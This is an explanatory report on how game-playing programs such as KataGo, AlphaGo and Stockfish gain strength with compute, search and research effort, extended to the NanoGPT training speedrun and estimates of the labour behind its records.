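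ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, according to Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF was superhuman and beat professional players. KataGo passed ELF's final strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

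KataGo's gains came from several improvements. It learns to predict the winner of each game, the final score and who will own each point on the board, so if it misjudges one corner, the correction applies to that corner. It runs a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, which produces more finished games for the same computation. It also starts with a small, fast network and switches to larger ones during training. Wu found in tests that the main techniques each contributed a similar amount.

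KataGo learned faster still in its later runs. The first serious run, in February 2019, lasted a week. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that the second run passed the first's final strength in little more than three days, on slightly less hardware. The second run lasted 19 days, and the third passed its final strength in 12 to 14.

### KataGo's rating curve

KataGo's project page has ratings for networks from throughout the third run, which lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary.

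| Days of training | Elo rating | Gain per day since the previous row | Doubling time of playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1,184 | – | – |
| 1.75 | −280 | 904 | 3 hours |
| 7.5 | 512 | 138 | 21 hours |
| 15.5 | 959 | 56 | 2 days |
| 38.5 | 1,293 | 15 | 8 days |
| 64.5 | 1,524 | 9 | 14 days |
| 117 | 1,687 | 3 | 39 days |
| 145.5 | 1,690 | 0.1 | about 3 years |
| 157 | 1,919 | 20 | 6 days |

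The doubling time lengthened in every row up to day 145. Progress slowed even though KataGo's developers increased the number of GPUs from 28 to 46 during the run and moved to larger networks. Larger networks have an advantage in these ratings because every network gets the same number of search steps per move. The second run followed the same pattern, gaining 670 points a day at first and 51 a day by the end.

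The jump in the last row came from cutting the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network's parameters. Large adjustments make early learning fast but keep the network from settling on precise values. After two cuts, the network gained 229 points in under two weeks. It had therefore not reached its limit when progress flattened before day 145, and cutting the rate earlier might have produced part of the final gain weeks sooner. AlphaGo Zero's curve depends on the same kind of schedule. In its three-day run, DeepMind cut the learning rate tenfold after 400,000 training steps and again after 600,000.

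In the forum thread, Wu offers the rule of thumb that, across many games, Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, so each doubling of the training adds about the same number of points. KataGo's third run fits this loosely. Between day 7.5 and day 157, the training time doubled about 4.4 times and the rating rose by 1,407 points, an average of about 320 per doubling. The gain ranged from almost nothing on the plateau to over 400 points per doubling in the second week.

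If each doubling of training time adds 320 points, it multiplies playing strength by about six. Strength then follows a steep power law, which is slower than exponential growth.

A fourth run began in November 2020 and is still going, using volunteers' GPUs. It had produced 59.7 million games by April 2024, 92.8 million by April 2026 and 106.3 million by November 2026. That is about 1.5 million a month on average, and at this pace the total would take another six years to double. If Elo grows with the logarithm of the data, a steady supply of games raises the rating more and more slowly.

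The ratings from this run, which start at 0 for random moves, support the same conclusion. In the forum thread, the strongest network had a rating of 13,227 some time in 2021. De Groot (2026), in the forum thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, gives a provisional rating of 14,156 for a new network in March 2026. A gain of about 930 points in roughly five years means that playing strength doubled about every seven months, compared with every month for AlphaGo from 2015 to 2017. The comparison is rough, because new games between old networks can shift the whole scale, and two ratings can't show how the pace of improvement varied between them.

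Some of the gains since 2021 came from better networks and training methods. In December 2022, users in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* tested a new 18-block network against the best 40-block one, with one second per move. The new network scored 65 points from 100 games, a lead of about 110 Elo points. The network that de Groot mentions came from an outside contributor, who trained it mostly on the project's existing games with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In August 2026 the run began switching to transformers, the type of network used in language models, and by November a transformer was the strongest network with a reliable rating. The developers suspect that training problems are still holding the transformers back. KataGo is still improving, though much more slowly than in its first weeks, with jumps when people change the design.

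A program can learn one part of the game rapidly even while its overall strength rises slowly. Many consider problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection from 1713, the hardest Go problem ever composed. In 2019, KataGo was as strong as ELF but could not handle this problem. The developers trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of its games from positions in the problem. According to Jane Street, it then found most of the surprising moves that human analysts had discovered and suggested a few new ones.

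### Did AlphaGo break the earlier trend?

Go programs had improved for decades before AlphaGo. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The early dates are partly informed guesses, since few programs entered human tournaments. The best program passed the best human in about 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half.

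AlphaGo improved by about 115 Elo points a month, at least about three times the average pace of the 30 years before it. KataGo's entire scale, from random moves to the network of March 2026, covers about 14,000 points. Even if the range from human beginners to the best humans spanned that whole scale, the average before AlphaGo would have been below 40 points a month. The true ratio is probably higher, because human beginners play much better than random and KataGo is far beyond the best humans.

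Progress varied a good deal around that average, and the date of AlphaGo's success was less surprising than its pace. Brundage reviewed earlier forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol began. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had simply extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade, so AlphaGo succeeded sooner than at least one leading expert expected.

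Progress slowed in the years after Yamashita's forecast, then picked up shortly before AlphaGo appeared, as other teams started using neural networks. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 improved by two or three amateur ranks in a few months with one or two people working on it, compared with 15 to 20 at DeepMind.

Brundage also argued that hardware explains a large part of AlphaGo's lead over these programs. The largest version in DeepMind's 2016 paper used 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs). Brundage found no rival with more than about 36 CPUs, and only Facebook's program definitely used GPUs, with up to 64. With a single GPU and 48 CPUs, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the unadjusted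 trend, but that it was unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

A larger cluster during games explains AlphaGo Fan's lead well, but it explains later gains less well. Master was about 1,700 Elo points stronger than Fan and ran on one machine with four TPUs, so more hardware during games cannot account for that gain. The break in the trend is therefore clearest in 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten its first professional. Training still took a lot of hardware. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years.

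## How much computation does each gain in strength cost?

AlphaGo's record can't show how much computation a gain in strength takes, because DeepMind changed the hardware, the network design and the length of training from one version to the next. In smaller games, training takes minutes or hours, so researchers can train hundreds of programs by the same method and vary only the amount of computation. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of Elo points, but that number differs a lot between games.

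### Hex on seven board sizes

Jones trained the roughly 200 Hex networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between every pair on the same board size.

During each training run, the network's rating follows a rough sigmoid, and small networks often level off well short of perfect play. Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with each amount of compute, and called this curve the compute frontier. Where the curve is rising, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the board size. On the largest board, about 2,000 points separate random play from perfect play, so going from one to the other takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

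Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The six steps from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 therefore multiply it by nearly 120,000, though the largest board still took less than three hours on a single GPU. Frontiers fitted to the small boards gave good forecasts for the larger ones, and the forecasts improved as Jones added more boards to the fit.

The slope is less certain. To check whether the pool of opponents had distorted the ratings, Jones also rated every snapshot by its games against one top program. The curves kept their shape but were noisier, and the slope was 600 points per tenfold increase in computation.

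### From a slope to an exponent

Because playing strength γ is proportional to 10^(r/400), an Elo rating r that rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute C gives a power law:

γ = k · C^α, with α = s/400

Neumann and Gros pointed out this connection and applied it to Jones's results. A slope of 500 gives an exponent of 1.25, so doubling the compute multiplies strength by about 2.4, enough to win 70% of games against the old version. Jones's fitted slope of 510 gives an exponent of 1.28, which Neumann and Gros round to 1.3.

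Jones's simpler rule, that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the games, corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, or 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. The difference between 67% and 70% is small for one doubling but compounds over many. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies strength by 1,000 with an exponent of 1 and by about 5,600 with an exponent of 1.25.

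A simple model, which Paul Christiano suggested to Jones, also gives an exponent of 1. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, the first player has the highest of the 300 two times out of three. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same result, that independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, as a baseline for agents built on language models. A system with a steeper curve uses its extra compute better than it would by making more independent tries. The curve for Hex training is slightly steeper than the baseline.

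### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. They varied the width of the networks from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times from different random starts. In both games, playing strength rose in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55. When there was enough compute that only network size limited strength, strength rose in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

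| What increases | Exponent | Elo per tenfold increase | Score against the old version after doubling it | Increase that doubles strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% | 1.7 times |
| Compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 3.5 times |
| Network size, Connect Four | 0.88 | 352 | 65% | 2.2 times |

Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so much steeper. The games differ, and Jones made the networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. Training settings may also matter, because Neumann and Gros deliberately kept their software's defaults instead of tuning them.

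The size exponent depends on the length of training. *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a smaller, earlier study by Neumann and Gros, found exponents of only 0.35 for Connect Four and 0.65 for Pentago with networks of two hidden layers. The pair trained these networks for a fifth as many steps as in their later work, which shows the slope getting steeper as training gets longer. Because the exponent depends on both the game and the training method, there is little reason to expect the same number in Go.

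The two exponents together give the best network size for a given amount of compute, C. A fully trained network's strength grows as N^0.88, where N is its number of parameters, and the best strength achievable with C grows as C^0.55. Both can hold only if the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more self-play. Training should stop well before the rating levels off, because by then a larger network would make better use of the compute.

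If the same law holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it. That would help explain the long, flat end of its learning curve. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation because Go is a far bigger game and DeepMind used a different type of network. A small network also runs faster, which matters when a program has limited time for each move.

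### From compute to time

How strength grows with time depends on how fast the compute accumulates.

On fixed hardware that performs c operations a day, total compute after t days is C = c · t. Substituting this into the power law gives

γ = k · c^α · t^α

r = 400 · α · log₁₀(t) + constant

Strength grows as a power of training time, t^α, so Elo grows as the logarithm of time. The relative growth rate of strength is α/t, which falls as training goes on. Doubling strength requires multiplying the training time by 2^(1/α). If α is 1.25, a program that has trained for 10 days doubles its strength by day 17, again by day 30, and again by day 53. If α is 0.55, the same doublings come on days 35, 124 and 438. These figures are optimistic for a single network, because the power law describes the best network for each compute budget, and any one network eventually falls below it.

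Now suppose that developers double the compute every T months, so that C = C₀ · 2^(t/T), with t in months. Then

γ = γ₀ · 2^(αt/T)

r = r₀ + 400 · α · log₁₀(2) · t/T

If strength is proportional to compute raised to the power α, and compute doubles every T months, then strength doubles every T/α months. Strength therefore grows exponentially, while Elo grows linearly. If compute doubles every six months, strength doubles about every 11 months with an exponent of 0.55 and about every 5 months with an exponent of 1.25. Elo rises by 132 points a year with the lower exponent and 301 with the higher.

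The table compares one machine training without pause (first two columns) with total compute that doubles every six months (last two columns). In both cases, strength is set to 1 at the end of the first year.

| End of year | Fixed hardware, α = 0.55 | Fixed hardware, α = 1.25 | Doubling compute, α = 0.55 | Doubling compute, α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
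| 4 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 181 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 13 | 208 | 185,000 |

As long as the method stays the same and the power law holds, strength grows exponentially only if compute does. If compute does grow exponentially, a small exponent makes the doubling time longer but doesn't prevent exponential growth in strength. A steady supply of compute isn't enough, however large the exponent, and self-play alone doesn't change this.

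AlphaGo's strength grew about 19,000-fold in the 15 months from the Fan version to Master. To produce that growth alone, compute would have had to increase about 2,600-fold if the exponent were 1.25, and about 60 million-fold if it were 0.55. But Go's own exponent may be much higher. KataGo's third run gained about 320 Elo points per doubling of training time, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 2.5 after allowing for the GPUs that its developers added. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase in compute would have been enough. The KataGo figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes gains from well-timed cuts in the learning rate and from larger networks, which need more computation during play. Compute's contribution to AlphaGo's growth therefore remains uncertain, but redesigning the network had a large effect, which is a good reason to think that compute was only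 part of the cause.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider what happens when two developers' compute grows at different rates. If one doubles its compute every six months and the other every year, the Elo gap between their programs widens by 66 points a year for as long as the power law holds with an exponent of 0.55. But against a fixed opponent, such as a human champion, both programs eventually win almost every game, and the difference between their scores shrinks toward zero. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion. An exponentially growing lead in strength can therefore matter a great deal in a match between the two programs but hardly at all to someone who only needs to beat a human.

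### Decades of faster hardware in chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs from the 1970s onwards, though usable hardware data for Go begin only in 1990. They measured the computing power each program used while playing, excluding training compute. They used positions examined per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go.

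| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |
| Elo gain per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Doubling time of playing strength | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Share of the variation in Elo that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

Both slopes correspond to an exponent of about 0.6. Multiplying each slope by the yearly growth in computing power gives 34 points a year for chess and 71 for Go, which is most of the actual gain in both games. This probably overstates the contribution of hardware, because software improved over the same decades and a regression on computing power alone also picks up some of the gains from better software. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing developers' own experiments and the large sums developers were willing to spend on faster machines.

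Hardware predicts strength much less accurately in Go than in chess. A Go program typically lies about 400 Elo points above or below the trend line for its hardware, a factor of ten in strength. In chess the typical distance is 180 points, a factor of just under three.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement takes exponential growth in computing power, which is true of Elo ratings but not of playing strength. They also fit a power law directly to the Elo ratings and get an exponent of 0.05. That exponent depends on the arbitrary zero point of the Elo scale, so its small size doesn't show that more computing power adds little strength.

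### Two video games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in single-player games. They trained programs without tree search on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with a series of dungeon levels. To get Elo ratings, they had every program play the same 1,024 instances of a game and counted the higher score in each as a win. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which gives exponents of 0.60 and 0.56.

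Zheng and colleagues also tested the law on results they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations, then trained programs with ten and a hundred times as much compute. At ten times the compute, the predictions were off by a little over 40 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high. With network sizes chosen using the fitted laws, the last tenfold increase added about 210 points in Starpilot but only about 120 in Craftax. That could be noise, or the Craftax curve could be starting to flatten.

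How well such a law fits depends heavily on how strength is measured. When Zheng and colleagues used the games' own scores instead of Elo, the same kind of law extrapolated poorly in Starpilot and did not fit the existing data in Craftax. A game's designers decide how many points each achievement is worth, so the score can jump or stall while the player improves steadily.

These exponents are close to the 0.55 found for Connect Four and Pentago. The programs and the games have so little in common that this may well be a coincidence, and Hex doesn't fit the pattern.

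### More training or more search

A developer can also use extra compute during play, to search longer before each move. Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and search on the 9-by-9 Hex board, with searches of 1 to 512 positions. A program with ten times the training compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, for example about 34 positions per move instead of 512.

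Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. This is probably because a search, unlike training, has to deal with only one position at a time. A program is trained only once but searches on every move, so more training makes sense if it will play a lot of games.

Extra search adds less strength as the search gets longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a chess network trained for 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, which cost $43 to rent. Its author, Bertil Braun, rated the finished network with different amounts of search against the Stockfish engine.

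| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain since the previous row | Exponent over that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 0.3 |

Part of the slowdown may come from how Braun ran the two longest searches. To save time, the program examined several positions at once, so it chose them with less information. But the exponent had already fallen by more than half when the program went from 1,000 to 10,000 searches, so a single power law doesn't describe the whole range.

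Longer search also can't always make up for a weaker network. Braun trained a small network, with about a thirteenth of the main network's parameters, to imitate the main one. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873, which is less than the main network reached with 1,000. A network can also be too large for a fixed amount of compute. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four program the same compute per move, larger networks ran fewer searches, and the steady improvement stopped beyond a certain network size.

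### Why strength follows a power law, and when it stops

In a follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for the cause in how often each position comes up. Word frequencies in a language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Neumann and Gros found nearly the same pattern in the positions from their training games, where the frequency of the nth most common position falls as 1/n^a, with a between about 0.8 and 1.0. The pattern arises because games branch. Every game passes through the starting position, far fewer reach any particular position after three moves, and hardly any share a position after twenty. Games between players who move at random show a similar pattern.

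In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory for language models that derives a power law from such frequencies. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often, and that each skill takes up the same amount of its capacity. A network twice as large therefore learns twice as many skills, but it needs the additional ones less often, so they improve its average result less.

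The Connect Four networks partly fit this theory. They were most accurate on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the finished programs chose their moves, the exponent for position frequency and the exponent for playing strength changed together. But accuracy declined gradually from common to rare positions, with no sharp cutoff between learned and unlearned ones. The theory's formula also requires *a* to be above 1, and it isn't in the training games. Neumann and Gros accept that they can't yet fully explain how the frequency of positions leads to Elo ratings.

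Neumann and Gros also found two games in which the power law does not hold. In checkers and in Oware, where players sow and capture seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point, and then larger networks played worse. Their earlier study had shown a steady rise in Oware. Oware programs that they trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached perfect play.

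Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. In Oware, the hundred or so most common positions are all openings, but more than 80% of the rest come from the end of the game. The larger networks evaluated these late positions more accurately than the smaller ones did, but the openings less accurately. This does more harm than good, because even a simple search can handle a nearly finished game, while a poor opening can lose the game.

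The largest Oware network learned the openings at first, then got worse at them late in training. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets the values of opening positions because they keep changing as the players improve, but retains those of late positions because a nearly finished game has the same winner throughout training. This is still a hypothesis. Removing all late positions from the training data does not solve the problem, and the effect is harder to trace in checkers.

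Zheng and colleagues also saw a brief reversal in Craftax. At one level of compute, a smaller network beat a larger one while the programs were switching from fighting enemies to entering the dungeon. With more compute, the larger network was ahead again. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every game or environment. The explanation for Oware gives no particular reason to expect a reversal in Go or chess, because neither game ends in a small set of nearly empty boards.

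## What do decades of work on chess programs show about sustained growth?

The scaling laws for self-play describe how extra computation affects a program whose method stays the same. Over decades, people also find better methods. Chess has the longest record of this at a single task, covering more than 60 years, while AlphaGo's fastest growth lasted 15 months.

### Sixty years of ratings

Thompson and colleagues measured a gain of 37.6 Elo points a year for chess programs, which amounts to 376 points per decade and about 2,300 between 1957 and 2019. Playing strength therefore grew roughly ninefold per decade and almost 700,000-fold in total. The total is less reliable than the rate because it depends on a long chain of opponents.

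The pace was also steady. The line on the Princeton chart is nearly straight, with no obvious bend even in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

The best programs are now far stronger than any human. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) puts Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the open-source engine, at about 3,300 on a list that rates engines by their games against each other. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2,839 in September 2025, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). If these ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would be expected to score about 7% of the points against Stockfish 8, but they come from separate pools of players, so the real figure could be quite different.

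Stockfish was still improving in 2024. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that better software added about 63 Elo points a year between 2013 and 2024. That is well above the long-run average of 37.6, but some of the difference may come from the self-play bias that DeepMind corrected for in AlphaGo's ratings. The engine has since reached version 19, which *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) cites.

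### Faster computers or better programs?

A chess program can improve because its computer gets faster or because its software makes better use of the same computer. In Thompson and colleagues' trend line, computing power accounts for most of the gain, but this probably overstates its share. Katja Grace found a more even split in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). In the fields Grace surveyed, which included chess and Go, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

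The cleanest way to separate the two is to run old and new software on the same computer, and then ask how much faster a computer the old software would need to keep up. If it needs twice the speed, the new version is twice as efficient. Erdil and colleagues estimate this from Stockfish's ratings, using a formula based on the project's measurements of how much extra speed helps:

efficiency gain = e^(ΔE/143)

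Here ΔE is the difference in Elo between two versions. Each doubling of efficiency corresponds to 99 points, so a 99-point gain is equivalent to running the older version on a computer twice as fast.

By this measure, Stockfish's software efficiency grew by 55% a year, or more than a hundredfold from 2013 to 2024. Over the longer period covered by Thompson and colleagues, the computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year. At 99 points per doubling, hardware growth at that rate adds about 46 points a year, while the software growth adds 63. If hardware kept to its long-run pace, software contributed somewhat more than half of the recent progress.

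The formula assumes that every doubling of speed adds the same number of points. Braun's tests of a chess network, described earlier, suggest that extra search adds fewer points as the search gets longer. If that also holds for Stockfish, faster hardware adds fewer points to the newest versions than the formula implies, and software accounts for a larger share of the progress.

Software progress was also uneven. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers introduced a lightweight neural network to evaluate positions, a technique from computer shogi. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, but it rarely produced a jump like this one in simulations.

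### The law of research progress

Better software takes work, so the next thing to know is how much work each improvement needs. Economists often use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil and colleagues apply it to chess:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k · R^a · A^(−b)

A is the efficiency of the technology and R is the research effort at a given time. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and k is a constant.

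The exponent a describes how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If a = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If a is smaller, twice the effort gives less than twice the growth rate, because the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b = 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain. If b = 1, the percentage gain from a given effort halves every time efficiency doubles.

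Exponential growth means that the left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. If b is above 0, A^(−b) shrinks as the technology improves, and R^a has to grow by enough to cancel this. R^a must therefore stay proportional to A^b. Writing g_A and g_R for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this means

a · g_R = b · g_A

g_A = (a/b) · g_R = r · g_R

The ratio r = a/b is called the returns to research effort and is unrelated to the r used earlier for a rating. If r is 0.5, effort that grows by 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of about 5% a year. Whenever b is above 0, steady exponential growth in efficiency requires exponentially growing effort, however large r is.

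If effort is constant, the equation implies that A^b grows linearly over time, so A eventually follows a power law, growing in proportion to t^(1/b). Efficiency rises without limit, but each doubling takes 2^b times as long as the one before.

### Returns to effort in computer chess

Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a platform where volunteers' computers play games to check whether a proposed change makes the engine stronger. The best fit has a = 0.392 and b = 0.476, which gives r = 0.825.

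With these exponents, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 31%, so making progress twice as fast takes nearly six times the effort. The table applies the exponents to an engine whose efficiency doubles in the first year, and compares constant effort with the effort needed to keep doubling efficiency every year.

| End of year | Efficiency with constant effort | Efficiency doubling every year | Effort needed for yearly doubling |
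|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 32 | 67 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,024 | 4,500 |

Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in Fishtest's activity gives a very different estimate, an r of 2.4. But this simpler method works best when both quantities are growing exponentially at steady rates. The fitted exponents imply that Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in effort could sustain. If effort kept growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall from 55% to about 19% a year, or from 63 Elo points a year to around 25.

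The estimate of r has a standard error of 0.15, so a rough 95% range runs from 0.5 to 1.1. This range covers only statistical noise, and the choice of data adds more uncertainty. Fishtest measures computing time that volunteers donate, not programmers' work, and it misses ideas from outside the project, such as the neural network from shogi. Causation could also run the other way, since people may donate more when the engine is improving quickly.

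Erdil and colleagues found evidence that the amount of testing matters. A model in which testing has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), though it predicts the last fifth of the data only slightly less well. They consider this evidence weaker than they would like and warn that a different model could overturn the result.

Chess also has lower estimated returns than the other software fields in the study. The median estimates are 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. But each estimate comes from a single average growth rate, and the 90% range for linear programming runs from 0.2 to 3.1.

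### A contest measured in seconds

Elo ratings have no natural zero, and the efficiency figures for chess depend on a conversion formula. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, avoids both problems. Training time has a natural zero, so we can say that one run is twice as fast as another without using a rating scale.

The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At 3.28, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 4% on average. Contestants can change almost anything about the method, but not the text.

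The starting point, in May 2024, was a 45-minute run by Andrej Karpathy and other contributors. The table shows how the record fell. The figures up to early 2025 come from the contest's log, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), and most of the later ones come from Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Time to halve the record at this pace |
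|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2024 | 45 minutes | 24.9 minutes | 5 months |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 24.9 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1.2 months |
| February to July 2025 | 3.0 minutes | about 3 minutes | almost no change |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | about 3 minutes | 85.6 seconds | 7 to 8 months |
| March to May 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 81.2 seconds | over 2 years |
| May to October 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 1.4 months |

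The record fell at a very uneven rate. A third of the way through the contest, it had already fallen fifteenfold. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then stalled near three minutes before a steady run of small improvements. In May 2026, three Yale students cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

Two records then cut the time tenfold. The first combined several changes and brought it from 67.6 seconds to 39.9. The second, set by Herman Brunborg in October 2026, brought it to 6.7. Brunborg used the machine's idle ordinary processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This change cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the earlier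 records since January 2025 combined.

The lookup table helps most with repeated text, such as quotations and stock phrases. Brunborg's record is therefore a huge gain at the contest's task but may be a much smaller gain at training language models in general.

### The labour behind each 1%

Progress could be uneven over time even if the return on work were steady, because people may have worked harder in some months than in others. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the return on work for the 82 records up to April 2026. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These six took about 142 hours and cut the training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

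For the remaining records, METR used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to estimate the hours from the code and discussions. The initial estimate was 10 hours per 1% gain, but the model's estimates were too low for the six records with known times. Correcting for this raised the figure to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500, and the whole contest up to that point took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

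Before the 19th record, in January 2025, each 1% gain cost about $200 of labour. After that, the cost stayed near $2,500 while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the law of research progress, a constant cost per percentage gain means b is about 0, so a constant amount of work would produce exponential growth.

METR was surprised by this and doubts that it holds over a wider range. The evidence is also too rough to rule out a moderate slowdown. If b were 0.476, as in the Stockfish fit, the effort needed for a 1% gain would have risen by about 39% while the speed doubled. METR's correction for underestimated hours alone has a 95% range from 1.07 to 2.62, and the estimates for individual records vary widely. One record took its contributor 40 hours, but the language model's estimate was about 7.

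The total also leaves out much of the work. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, nearly a third of METR's figure for everyone combined. The total also excludes the hours of researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed.

Brunborg's record, an 83% cut, then departed from the earlier pattern. It is equivalent to about 177 successive cuts of 1%, which would take some 2,800 hours at METR's rate, more hours than METR estimated for the contest's first two years. METR had noted that its method works best when progress is smooth, and a return measured over one smooth period can't predict how large a gain a new idea will produce.

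### Where the progress came from

Progress in a field compounds by itself if the field's own product helps to make the next improvement. Chess programs help only slightly with theirs. A stronger engine can produce better training games for a neural network, but it doesn't make computers faster or give volunteers more of them. The chip industry supplied the faster computers, which it developed largely for other customers, and shogi programmers supplied the neural evaluation.

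The speedrun has a more direct feedback loop. When a training run takes 3 minutes instead of 45, a contestant can test 15 times as many ideas on the same chips. This would have mattered a lot if computing time had been scarce, but the two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck.

Most of those ideas came from outside the contest. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. One record cut training time by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released library.

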